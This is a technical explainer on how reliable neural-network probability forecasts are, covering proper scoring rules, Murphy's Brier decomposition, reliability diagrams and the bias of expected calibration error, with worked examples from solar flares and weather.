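# Calibrated Probability Forecasts from Neural Networks: Measuring Reliability and Acting on It

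## What does a neural network's probability forecast say?

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each possible outcome of a future event. When exactly one of a fixed set of outcomes will occur, these numbers are called category probabilities and add up to 1. Neural networks, computer programs with many adjustable weights fitted to past data, now produce such forecasts for rain, solar flares, seasonal temperatures and much else. Whether someone can take a forecast of 30% at face value depends on how earlier forecasts compared with what happened.

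Solar flares, which are bursts of radiation from the Sun, make a simple example because the forecast has only two outcomes. Astronomers grade flares by peak X-ray brightness, and the three strongest classes are C, M and X, each ten times as bright as the one before. *Reliable Probability Forecast of Solar Flares* (Nishizuka, Kubo and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that forecasts whether an active region will produce a flare of class M or above in the next 24 hours. Software finds the active regions in satellite images and computes 79 measurements for each, including the sunspot area, the magnetic flux and the X-ray emission of the previous two hours. From these, the network computes the probability of a flare of at least class M and the probability of no such flare. If the first is 0.30, the second is 0.70.

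Other forecasts have categories with a natural order, such as the monthly and seasonal outlooks from NOAA, the US government's weather and ocean agency. For each place, its forecasters divide the climate record of 1991–2020 into thirds, called above, near and below normal, and give the probability that the coming month will fall in each. When nothing favours one outcome, each third gets 33.3%. If the forecasters give above-normal temperature a 40% chance, the agency's convention keeps near normal at 33.3%, which leaves 26.7% for below normal. Readers of the coloured maps easily miss that the 40% is only the chance of landing in the top third and doesn't indicate how far above normal the month will be.

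Forecasters choose how many categories to use. *Applications of machine learning to predict seasonal precipitation for East Africa* (2024) uses thirds, while *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) uses fifths for temperature and rainfall three and four weeks ahead.

### From raw outputs to probabilities

A network passes its inputs through a series of layers, each of which forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple function to them. The last layer produces one number per category, the logit. Logits can be negative or larger than 1, and they need not add up to anything in particular, so they are not yet probabilities. The usual conversion is the softmax function, a name that Bridle, in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, proposed for it. Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and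 divides each result by the total:

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Suppose a temperature network outputs logits of 2, 1 and 0 for above, near and below normal. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, in the same order as the logits. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same result. Each increase of 1 in the difference between two logits multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.718.

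Softmax guarantees numbers that have the form of probabilities. It would do the same for a network with random weights, so any connection with the weather or the Sun has to come from training. The training data consist of past cases, each with its inputs and the category that in fact occurred. For every case the training program computes the cross-entropy, with y_k equal to 1 for the category that occurred and 0 for the others:

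cross-entropy = −Σ_k y_k log p_k

All terms but one are zero, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. In the temperature example, the loss is 0.41 if the month turns out above normal, 1.41 if near normal and 2.41 if below. The program then adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss over all past cases.

Bridle justifies the logarithm by considering random draws from the network's forecasts. If we draw a category for each past case using the network's probabilities, the chance that every draw is correct is the product of the probabilities assigned to the actual outcomes. Maximizing this product is the same as minimizing the sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities.

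With softmax, the slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the forecast probability minus the outcome. If the month in the example comes out near normal, the slopes are 0.67, −0.76 and 0.09, so a training step lowers the logit for above normal, raises the one for near normal and slightly lowers the third. Suppose that many past cases had identical inputs and that 60% of them turned out above normal. Averaged over those cases, the slope for that category is the forecast probability minus 0.60, which is zero only when the network's output is 0.60. Training therefore fits the weights to past frequencies. A real network has limited data, so testing it on new cases is the only way to find out whether its probabilities match the frequencies in those cases.

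### Reliability

Collect every occasion on which a forecaster gave an event 30%. If the event followed on about 30% of them, and the same holds for the other probabilities the forecaster uses, the forecasts are reliable. In symbols, for every forecast value p:

P(event | forecast = p) = p

The vertical bar means "given that", so reliability is a conditional frequency, meaning how often the event happens among the cases that share a forecast. The statistics paper *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* defines it using rain. Over a very long run of forecasts, a forecaster is well calibrated if, among the days when the forecast probability of rain was close to a given value, the proportion on which it rained equals that value. This must hold for every value. The paper notes that calibration is also called reliability.

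In practice, forecasters' probabilities can differ widely from the observed frequencies. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 forecasts of rain made at the US Weather Bureau. Rain followed 7% of the forecasts below 20%, which is about right, but only half of those at 80% or above. The high forecasts were overconfident, meaning more extreme than the frequencies justified, and Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale.

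Because the definition concerns a group of cases, one outcome can neither confirm nor refute a 30% forecast. Say the forecast is for a flare tomorrow. If no flare comes, that is what happens seven times in ten when the forecast is right. If a flare does come, that happens three times in ten, which is hardly astonishing. A single day can refute only a forecast of 0 or 100%. The online guide *Forecast verification*, which meteorologists maintain, accordingly recommends checking sets of forecasts against sets of outcomes. Ten forecasts of 30% without a single event would already look suspicious, since a reliable forecaster would see such a run only about 3% of the time if the ten days were independent. (Flare days are not. They come in clusters.)

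A single outcome gives some evidence about which of two forecasters to prefer. If one gave the flare a 60% chance, the other gave it 30%, and it happened, the first forecaster had assigned twice as much probability to the outcome. Scores add up this evidence over a long record of forecasts.

### Base rates and scores

A forecast's score needs something to compare it with, and the simplest alternative forecast is the base rate, the long-run frequency of the category, which meteorologists call climatology. When the categories are thirds of a climate record, each has a base rate of one in three by construction. For solar flares, the base rate has to be calculated from observations. Camporeale and Berger (2025), in *Verification of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center solar flare forecast (1998-2024)*, examined 9,828 days and found at least one M-class flare on 2,021 of them and at least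 one X-class flare on 254, which gives base rates of about 21% and 2.6% per day.

These figures are for the whole visible Sun. In the data of Nishizuka and colleagues, where each case is a single active region, the base rate for class M or above is only 3.2%. A forecast of 20% is unremarkable for the whole Sun but about six times the base rate for one region, so a probability means little unless the reader knows exactly which event it refers to. Someone who forecasts the base rate every day will be reliable as long as that rate doesn't change, but their forecasts will never distinguish dangerous days from quiet ones. Doing so requires resolution and sharpness, which are separate from reliability.

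The best-known score for probabilities is Brier's. In its modern form for a yes-or-no event it is the mean squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

The Brier score runs from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 when the event happens and 0.09 when it does not. Brier's original version sums the squared differences over all the categories, so for two categories it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern figure. In his example, ten rain forecasts scored 0.19 on this original scale, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. Forecasting 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42, even though nobody could have known in advance that 0.3 was the best constant. Forecasting a climatological value of 0.2 every time would have scored 0.44.

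Brier's aim was a score that nobody could play. He complained that under the existing systems forecasters often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to analyse the weather. His score removes that temptation, and the proof takes two lines. Let q be the true probability of the event and p the forecast. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the forecast, and the squared term is smallest, at zero, when p = q. If q is 0.3, a forecast of 0.3 has an expected score of 0.21, a forecast of 0.5 has 0.25, and a forecast of 0 has 0.30. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". The same algebra holds if q is the probability the forecaster believes, so forecasters who want the best expected score should report their beliefs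 unchanged.

A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the honest one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call it strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. Some plausible scores are not proper, such as the absolute difference between the forecast p and the outcome y. If the forecaster believes the event has probability q, the expected difference is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p. When q is 0.3, this is lowest at p = 0, so a forecaster who believes there is a 30% chance of rain would do best by forecasting 0%. Counting how often the most probable category occurs is proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same score and a forecaster who believes one gains nothing by reporting it instead of the other.

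The logarithmic score, which Gneiting and Raftery trace to work by Good in 1952, is also strictly proper. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. Its negative is the cross-entropy loss used to train neural networks. Training with this loss therefore optimizes a proper scoring rule, which is a good reason to hope that the network's probabilities will be sensible.

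The logarithmic and Brier scores differ most when a near-certain forecast turns out wrong. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the Brier score for that case is 0.98 and the logarithmic penalty is 4.6. If the forecast was 0.1%, the Brier score is only slightly higher, at 0.998, but the logarithmic penalty is 6.9. At a forecast of zero, the logarithmic penalty is infinite. NOAA never lets the probability of any third of the historical record fall below 3.3%, reasoning that no outcome can be ruled out a month ahead. A forecaster who expects to be judged by the logarithmic score has good reason to set a similar minimum.

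Raw scores do not compare well across events. Over the days that Camporeale and Berger counted, a constant forecast of the base rate would have a Brier score of 0.163 for M-class flares and 0.025 for X-class flares. The second figure looks far better, yet neither forecast involves any skill; X-class flares are just rarer. Even "never" would score 0.026 for them. The skill score corrects for this by measuring improvement over a reference forecast, usually the base rate, as a share of the improvement that perfection would bring:

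skill = (score − reference score) / (perfect score − reference score)

For the Brier score, where a perfect forecast scores 0, skill is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's score to the reference's. A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 means no improvement over the reference, and a negative value means the forecast did worse than the reference. The flare network in *SHAPE* (2026) had a Brier score of 0.197 over a 100-day test, against 0.235 for the base rate. Its skill was about 0.16, which means its squared error was roughly a sixth lower than that of the base-rate forecast.

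The 0.16 measures skill relative to the base rate, and the network may not have the same advantage over other simple methods. In the same test, predicting that tomorrow will be like today did marginally better than the network on two scores for yes-or-no forecasts. Those scores do not grade probabilities, so this result does not contradict the 0.16. Gneiting and Raftery also caution that a skill score is generally not proper, even when it is built from a proper score, so a forecaster can improve it by reporting probabilities that differ from their true beliefs. For the Brier skill score, this gain becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows, so the problem matters mainly for short records.

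Nearly all of this is older than its use in machine learning. Brier cited papers from 1906 and 1920 on weighting forecasts and on stating the chance of rain as a percentage. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), proper scoring rules developed into a principled method during the 1970s, with applications in meteorology, economics and psychology. Bridle's paper on softmax came about four decades after Brier's. Meteorology and machine learning still use different terms. Machine-learning researchers say "calibration" where meteorologists say "reliability", "class frequencies" where they say "climatology", and "evaluating predictions against labels" where they say "verifying forecasts against observations".

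## Why is reliability not enough?

Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days. One forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain every day. Another gives a 10% chance on 60 of the days, 6 of which are rainy, and a 60% chance on the other 40, 24 of which are rainy. Both forecasters are perfectly reliable, but only the second helps someone choose a day for an outdoor wedding, because the first gives the same forecast every day. Bröcker (2008) points out in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that reliability is easy to achieve if the forecasts don't have to be informative.

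### Resolution, sharpness and discrimination

The second forecaster's advantage is resolution, which is how much the observed frequencies differ between cases that received different forecasts. If we group the days by forecast and find how often it rained in each group, resolution is the squared difference between each group's frequency and the base rate, averaged over all the days. The constant forecaster has a single group whose frequency is the base rate, so its resolution is zero. The other forecaster's resolution is 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.3)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.06, where the 0.1 and 0.6 inside the parentheses are observed frequencies. The forecasts affect resolution only through how they group the days.

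Sharpness is how far the forecasts lie from the base rate, or how close they come to 0 and 1. One measure is the average squared distance between the forecasts and the base rate, which is again 0 for the constant forecaster and 0.06 for the other. This calculation uses nothing about the outcomes except the base rate, so forecasters can be as sharp as they like, even when they are often wrong. For example, a forecaster who only ever says 0% or 100% might predict rain on 30 days and be right on 15 of them, while another 15 rainy days follow forecasts of 0%. These forecasts are as sharp as possible, but their Brier score is 0.30, which is worse than the 0.21 for a constant forecast of 30%.

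Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate cases where the event happens from cases where it does not. We can measure it by comparing the forecasts for rainy days with those for dry days. A common measure is the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots the share of rainy days that get a warning against the share of dry days that do, as the warning threshold changes. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen rainy day had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen dry day, with ties counting half. A constant forecast gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1. The forecaster who says 10% or 60% gets 0.79.

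The area under the ROC curve depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged. Glahn (2004) considers this a major deficiency, since badly calibrated forecasts can score as well as well-calibrated ones.

High resolution usually comes with good discrimination, but not always. A forecaster who gives a 100% chance of rain before every dry day and 0% before every rainy one has the highest possible resolution, because the observed frequencies in the two groups are 0 and 1, but has an ROC area of zero. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, describes a similar forecaster of a continuous quantity, who knows everything that can be known in advance but reports it with the wrong sign. This forecaster has the same resolution as one who reports the information correctly, but five times the mean squared error.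 Anyone who noticed the pattern could reverse the forecasts.

Writers have used "sharpness" to mean different things. Pohle notes that Sanders used it in 1963 for a quantity that depends on the outcomes, and Bröcker says that some people use it to mean resolution.

### Murphy's decomposition

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) how reliability and resolution combine in the Brier score. Let group k contain a share w_k of the days, all with the forecast P_k, and let the event happen on a fraction o_k of them. By the algebra that shows the Brier score to be proper, with the observed frequency o_k in place of the true probability, the average squared error in the group is

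(P_k − o_k)² + o_k(1 − o_k)

Now average over the groups. The group frequencies average to the base rate ō, and their squares average to ō² plus the variance of the frequencies, Σ w_k(o_k − ō)². The average of o_k(1 − o_k) is therefore ō(1 − ō) minus that variance, and the whole score is

Brier score = Σ w_k(P_k − o_k)² − Σ w_k(o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

Meteorologists call the three terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty.

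The name "reliability" is confusing because the term is a penalty. It is zero for perfectly reliable forecasts and grows as they become less reliable, so a high value is bad. Pohle calls it miscalibration, which is clearer. Resolution is subtracted, so higher resolution improves the score.

Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so it is the same for everyone who forecasts the same events. It is 0.25 when the base rate is 50% and close to zero for events that nearly always or nearly never happen. This is why a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season scores so well. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, uses that forecast as an example of high quality but little value.

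Now take a record with faults. Over 100 days, a forecaster says 10% on 50 days, and the event happens on 10 of them. On the other 50 days the forecast is 60%, and the event happens on 20. The observed frequencies are 20% and 40%, and the base rate is 30%:

reliability term = 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.2)² + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4)² = 0.025

resolution = 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.3)² + 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.3)² = 0.010

uncertainty = 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21

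Brier score = 0.025 − 0.010 + 0.21 = 0.225

A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21, so this forecaster did worse than the base rate. The forecasts are still informative, since the event was twice as common after a forecast of 60% as after one of 10%. Replacing every 10% with 20% and every 60% with 40% removes the penalty and lowers the score to 0.20, which beats the base rate. Sharpness falls from 0.065 to 0.010, while resolution stays at 0.010.

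Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that each of the three terms is either a Brier score or a difference between two. Reliability is how much worse the original forecasts score than the corrected ones (0.225 − 0.20 = 0.025). Resolution is how much better the corrected forecasts score than the base rate (0.21 − 0.20 = 0.01). Uncertainty is the base rate's score (0.21).

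The table compares all the forecasters so far. Each has 100 days with 30 events.

| Forecasts | Sharpness | Reliability term (penalty) | Resolution | ROC area | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 10% and 60%, both reliable | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Only 0% and 100%, half the rain announcements right | 0.21 | 0.107 | 0.017 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 10% and 60%, observed 20% and 40% | 0.065 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.62 | 0.225 |
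| The same record, changed to 20% and 40% | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| 0% and 100%, always wrong | 0.37 | 1 | 0.21 | 0 | 1 |

The forecaster who says only 0% and 100% has higher resolution and better discrimination than the one with the faulty record, but a worse Brier score, because the penalty for overconfidence outweighs the gain in resolution.

Bröcker proved that every strictly proper score splits in the same way, even with more than two categories. With the logarithmic penalty, the faulty record scores 0.649, the base rate 0.611 and the corrected forecasts 0.587. The reliability term is about 0.063 and the resolution about 0.024. A network can therefore lower its training loss by becoming more reliable or by gaining resolution.

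The derivation requires every forecast in a group to be identical. Networks rarely output the same number twice, so people usually sort the forecasts into bins, and then the three terms no longer add up to the score. If we put all 100 days of the faulty record into one bin, the mean forecast is 35%, the reliability term is 0.0025 and the resolution is zero. The three terms then total 0.2125, but the score is 0.225. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe show in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that the missing part is the variance of the forecasts within each bin, minus twice their covariance with the outcomes. In this record that is 0.0625 − 0.05 = 0.0125, which equals the gap. For 4,928 forecasts of sea surface temperature in the Pacific, they found that the three-term sum overstated the true score by up to 25% when there were few bins.

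The base rate can also be too weak a standard of comparison. If a record has a trend, or if one year tends to resemble the last, even a simple forecast can beat the base rate and so show some resolution. Siegert examined 27 years of forecasts of European summer temperature, using a score that extends the Brier score to continuous quantities. The resolution was 0.079 °C relative to the long-run distribution of temperatures, but only 0.043 °C relative to a forecast built from the previous summer's temperature. A forecaster could therefore have achieved much of the apparent resolution using only the previous summer's temperature.

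### Sharpness subject to calibration

Neither sharpness nor reliability alone guarantees a good forecast, so an obvious idea is to ask for both. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend maximizing sharpness subject to calibration, which means choosing the sharpest of the reliable forecasts.

For continuous quantities such as wind speed, the forecast is a whole probability distribution, and a sharper forecast is a narrower one. In one simulation, each of 10,000 outcomes was the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part. An ideal forecaster knew the predictable part in advance, while a climatological forecaster knew only the long-run distribution of outcomes. Both gave ranges that were supposed to contain the outcome 90% of the time. The ideal forecaster's ranges did so 90.0% of the time and the climatological forecaster's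 90.7%, so this check gives no reason to prefer either. But the ideal forecaster's ranges were narrower, with an average width of 3.29 compared with 4.65.

Gneiting and his co-authors conjectured the principle but left open which kind of calibration it needed. Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, proved it for forecasts that are reliable in the sense used here. For the Brier score, the argument is that a reliable forecast of p has an expected score of p(1 − p), which depends only on the forecast and shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. The sharpest reliable forecaster therefore has the best expected score.

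The three reliable forecasters in the table have sharpness of 0, 0.01 and 0.06, and scores of 0.21, 0.20 and 0.15. Each score is 0.21 minus the sharpness, because sharpness and resolution are the same sum when P_k equals o_k.

Without the condition, the rule fails. The faulty record is slightly sharper than the best of the reliable forecasters but scores worse than the base rate. If its forecasts had been reliable, their expected score would have been 0.165 (the average of 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.6 × 0.4), but they scored 0.225.

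This limits how much the principle helps in practice, since few forecasts are perfectly reliable. Tsyplakov concedes that perfect reliability may be out of reach, and Pohle expects some miscalibration in nearly all real forecasts. Forecasters may also have to choose between using imperfect information and ignoring it. In Pohle's version of the simulation, one forecaster sees the knowable part of the outcome with random noise added, and uses that value as the forecast without adjusting for the noise. If the noise has a variance of 2, this forecaster's mean squared error is 3, while ignoring the information gives an error of 2. Shrinking each forecast to a third of its size lowers the error to 1.67, which is better than ignoring the information.

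Pohle therefore replaces sharpness with resolution and drops the condition that forecasts be calibrated. A good forecaster keeps miscalibration low and resolution high, and the score determines the trade-off between them. This principle follows directly from Murphy's decomposition and also applies to unreliable forecasts. Sharpness is still easier to measure, especially when the forecast is a full distribution, because measuring resolution requires an estimate of what tends to happen after each forecast.

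### What relabelling can repair

If every 10% forecast is changed to 20% and every 60% forecast to 40%, days that shared a forecast still share one, and no two groups merge. Resolution depends only on the sizes of the groups and their observed frequencies, so it stays the same. The ROC area also stays the same, as long as the new forecasts keep the old order.

To gain resolution, the forecaster would have to split the groups, for example by finding out which of the 50 days with a 60% forecast were more dangerous. The forecast itself doesn't help with this, because it is the same for all 50 days. Zhu and Ebert therefore treat reliability, but not resolution, as something forecasters can always correct statistically, at least in principle. Relabelling forecasts can also destroy resolution if it merges groups. Changing both forecasts to 30% would make the record perfectly reliable but worsen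 the score from 0.20 to 0.21.

Bröcker's stronger result is that replacing each forecast with the event's true frequency after that forecast gives the best expected score that any forecast derived from the original numbers can achieve. If the true frequencies are 20% and 40%, no one who sees only this forecaster's output can expect to score better than 0.20.

In practice, we don't know the true frequencies. The 20% and 40% came from the same 100 days we then used to score them, which makes the correction look better than it is. Methods for recalibrating networks estimate the corrected probabilities from separate data, and those estimates can be poor.

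### Information that the forecast leaves out

Relabelling cannot bring the faulty record below 0.20, but a better forecaster with the same weather data might. Murphy's decomposition doesn't indicate how much better. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, address this by splitting the remainder in two. Let S be the network's forecast, C the true frequency of the event among cases with that forecast, and Q its true frequency among cases with the same inputs. With E for the average over cases,

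Brier score = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)]

The first term is the reliability penalty. The second is the information lost when the network gives the same forecast to cases it could have distinguished by their inputs. The third is the uncertainty that would remain even if the network used its inputs perfectly. The second and third terms add up to Murphy's uncertainty term minus his resolution term.

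In the paper's example, half the cases have a 90% chance of the event and half have a 10% chance. The inputs show which kind each case is, but the model forecasts 50% for all of them. It is perfectly reliable, and its Brier score is 0.25, made up of 0.16 for information loss and 0.09 for remaining uncertainty. A 50% forecast for a fair coin also scores 0.25, but all of that is remaining uncertainty. Murphy's terms are the same in both cases (no reliability penalty, no resolution and an uncertainty of 0.25), even though a better model could reduce the first score to 0.09 and no model could reduce the second.

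Each of the three terms has a different remedy. Relabelling can reduce only the first, the reliability penalty. Reducing information loss takes a better model, and reducing the third term takes better inputs. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado tested this on simulated data, where they knew the true probabilities. Relabelling brought the reliability penalty close to zero and left information loss essentially unchanged. A model with two inputs lost much less information than a model with one, and reducing the forecasts to a few distinct values increased information loss.

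The 2026 paper derives the formula for any proper score; for the Brier score, it agrees with a result Tasche published in 2021. The formula's main weakness is that Q is unknown outside simulations. Users have to approximate Q with a powerful reference model, and any information that this model also misses will look like uncertainty that cannot be removed. On real loan data, relabelling improved the logarithmic penalty of a simple statistical model from 0.73 to 0.55 but worsened that of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, from 0.52 to 0.63. A relabelling estimated from a limited sample may not be the one that is best in theory.

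The paper also gives an example in which an unreliable forecast scores better than two reliable ones. Two forecasters each say either 25% or 75%, and all four combinations are equally common. The event never happens when both say 25%, always happens when both say 75%, and happens half the time when they disagree. Each forecaster is reliable, with a Brier score of 0.188. Averaging their forecasts produces an unreliable one, because the event never happens when the average is 25% and always happens when it is 75%. But the average separates the cases better, with a resolution of 0.125 instead of 0.063. This outweighs its reliability penalty of 0.031, so its Brier score is lower, at 0.156. Replacing its 25% with 0% and its 75% with 100% would lower the score further, to 0.125.

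## How is reliability measured from a limited record?

Reliability concerns long-run frequencies, but a real record holds a limited number of forecasts, so chance moves the observed frequencies away from the true ones. Suppose a network has given 20 forecasts of 30% and they are perfectly reliable. The event will happen between three and nine times in about nine out of ten such records. An observed frequency from 15% to 45% is therefore no evidence against the network.

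### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against forecast probability. To draw one for a yes-or-no event such as rain, we sort the forecasts into bins. NOAA's *Probability Verification*, for example, uses ten bins, each ten percentage points wide. For each bin, we plot how often the event happened against the mean forecast. Reliable forecasts give points near the diagonal, where the two are equal. A histogram underneath shows how many forecasts fell in each bin.

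The table does this for an invented record of 1,000 rain forecasts in five bins. It rained 300 times, so the base rate is 30%.

| Bin | Number of forecasts | Mean forecast | Observed frequency | No-skill line | 90% range if reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 400 | 8% | 11% | 19% | 6–10% |
| 20–40% | 250 | 29% | 28% | 29.5% | 24–34% |
| 40–60% | 150 | 49% | 44% | 39.5% | 42–56% |
| 60–80% | 120 | 70% | 55% | 50% | 63–77% |
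| 80–100% | 80 | 90% | 67.5% | 60% | 84–95% |

Some diagrams place each point at the middle of its bin. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, recommends placing it at the bin's mean forecast instead. In the lowest bin, the mean forecast was 8% and the observed frequency was 11%. Plotting that point at the bin's middle, 10%, would make the forecasts look almost perfectly calibrated.

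The second column is the histogram, which shows how sharp the forecasts are and which points are based on few cases. In the example diagram in the Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams*, the event is a temperature in the top fifth of the record, and most forecasts are below the base rate of 20%. Forecasts above 40% are less common, so there is less evidence about them.

The no-skill line marks where forecasts do no better than the base rate. It runs midway between the diagonal and a horizontal line at the base rate, because in Murphy's decomposition a bin's reliability penalty and its resolution cancel when the observed frequency is halfway between the forecast and the base rate. Points on the same side of the line as the diagonal improve the score, and every bin in the table is on that side. In the faulty record from the previous section, the 10% forecasts lay exactly on the line.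 The 60% forecasts had an observed frequency of 40%, below the line's 45%, so that forecaster did worse than the base rate.

The table shows the usual pattern of overconfidence. It rained more often than forecast after low forecasts and less often after high ones, so the curve is flatter than the diagonal and crosses it near the base rate. The Met Office's example is also overconfident, since the event happens about 55% of the time when the forecast is 65%. That is still well above the no-skill line, which is at 42.5% for that forecast.

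Underconfident forecasts give a reliability curve steeper than the diagonal. An example from seasonal forecasting is the "signal-to-noise paradox", in which a climate model predicts the real climate better than it predicts its own simulations. *On the relationship between reliability diagrams and the "signal-to-noise paradox"* (Strommen, MacRae and Christensen, 2023) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the paradox is equivalent to a reliability curve with a slope above 1.

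The whole curve lies below the diagonal if the forecasts are too high throughout, and above it if they are too low. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) found that day-ahead solar flare forecasts from the Royal Observatory of Belgium and Trinity College Dublin were too high in this way. A flat curve at the base rate means the forecasts have no resolution.

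### How bins change the picture

Suppose a network forecast a 38% chance of rain on 20 days, of which 4 were wet, and 42% on another 20 days, of which 12 were wet. If a boundary between bins falls at 40%, the diagram has two points, at observed frequencies of 20% and 60%, each 18 percentage points from the diagonal. If a single bin runs from 30% to 50%, the only point lies on the diagonal, because the mean forecast is 40% and it rained on 16 of the 40 days. Forty days are too few to tell whether the forecasts are reliable. If they were, 4 or fewer wet days in the 38% group would happen about 7% of the time, and 12 or more in the 42% group about 8% of the time.

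Reliability diagrams of real forecasts can be just as unstable. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, examined 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger. The same forecasts produced drastically different diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins. Using bins with equal numbers of forecasts doesn't solve the problem, since many forecasts may share the value at the boundary between two bins.

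No bin width is ideal. *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* explains that wide bins average away noise but also hide real variation, while narrow bins keep both.

### Consistency bars

In *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, Bröcker and Smith (2006) add consistency bars, which show how far each point could stray from the diagonal by chance if the forecasts were reliable. To compute the bars by resampling, a computer draws as many forecasts as the record holds, at random and with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. It then replaces the real outcomes with simulated ones, in which the event happens with exactly the forecast probability. For example, a 70% forecast of rain gets a wet day with probability 0.7.

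These artificial forecasts are reliable by construction. The computer sorts them into the same bins, records the frequency of the event in each, and repeats the whole procedure perhaps 1,000 times. For each bin, the consistency bar is the range containing the middle 90% of the frequencies.

The last column of the table approximates these bars using the binomial distribution, which describes the number of events in independent trials. The lowest bin and the two highest lie outside their ranges. If the forecasts were reliable, at least one of the five points would fall outside its 90% bar about 40% of the time, so a single point outside would be weak evidence against reliability. Three or more would fall outside less than 1% of the time, so this record is good evidence of overconfidence.

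A point inside its bar does not prove that the forecasts are reliable. With few forecasts, the bars are wide, so even a seriously overconfident network can pass the check.

### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning researchers often reduce the diagram to one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between mean forecast and observed frequency, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin:

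ECE = Σ_k (n_k / N) |p̄_k − ō_k|

Here n_k is the number of forecasts in bin k, N is the total, p̄_k is the mean forecast in the bin and ō_k is the observed frequency. For the table,

ECE = 0.40 × 0.03 + 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.05 + 0.12 × 0.15 + 0.08 × 0.225 = 0.058

The forecasts are thus off by about six percentage points on average.

The ECE is biased upwards. Chance makes some observed frequencies too high and others too low, but these errors can't cancel because the ECE uses the absolute value of each gap. With 1,000 perfectly reliable forecasts near 50%, split into ten bins of 100, the observed frequency in each bin has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05. For a roughly normal distribution, the average absolute deviation is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, so chance alone gives an ECE of about 0.04.

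With four times as many forecasts in each bin, this falls to 0.02. If we instead divide the original 1,000 forecasts into 100 bins of ten, it rises to about 0.12.

An ECE therefore means little without the number of forecasts and bins. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.010 for its image classifier and 0.044 to 0.102 for the methods it compares it with. The standard test set for these images has 10,000 cases. With ten bins, chance would contribute at most about 0.013, which could explain much or all of the 0.010 but not the higher values. On a test set of 1,000 cases, even a perfectly reliable classifier could get an ECE of 0.04.

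The bias can also distort comparisons because, as *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) points out, its size may differ from model to model. If all 1,000 forecasts near 50% fall in one bin, chance contributes about 0.013 to the measured error, compared with 0.04 when they are spread evenly over ten. A network that uses more of the bins can therefore look less reliable than one that uses few.

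*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* also proposes estimating the bias and subtracting it, a method it describes as a heuristic. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes the procedure. For each bin, a computer draws new frequencies from a normal distribution centred on the observed frequency, with the spread that chance would produce. It calculates the ECE from these new frequencies, and the average increase over the original ECE is the estimate of the bias. In the example with ten bins of 100, this correction lowers the average ECE from 0.040 to about 0.023, so it removes less than half of the error.

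Correcting for chance works better with squared gaps than with absolute ones. For a bin of n forecasts with nearly the same value, subtracting ō(1 − ō)/(n − 1) from the squared gap removes, on average, exactly what chance adds. The corrected value can be negative, and often is when the forecasts are reliable. If the forecasts are unreliable, averaging within bins can still hide part of their error. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives how fast this remaining bias shrinks as the bins become narrower.

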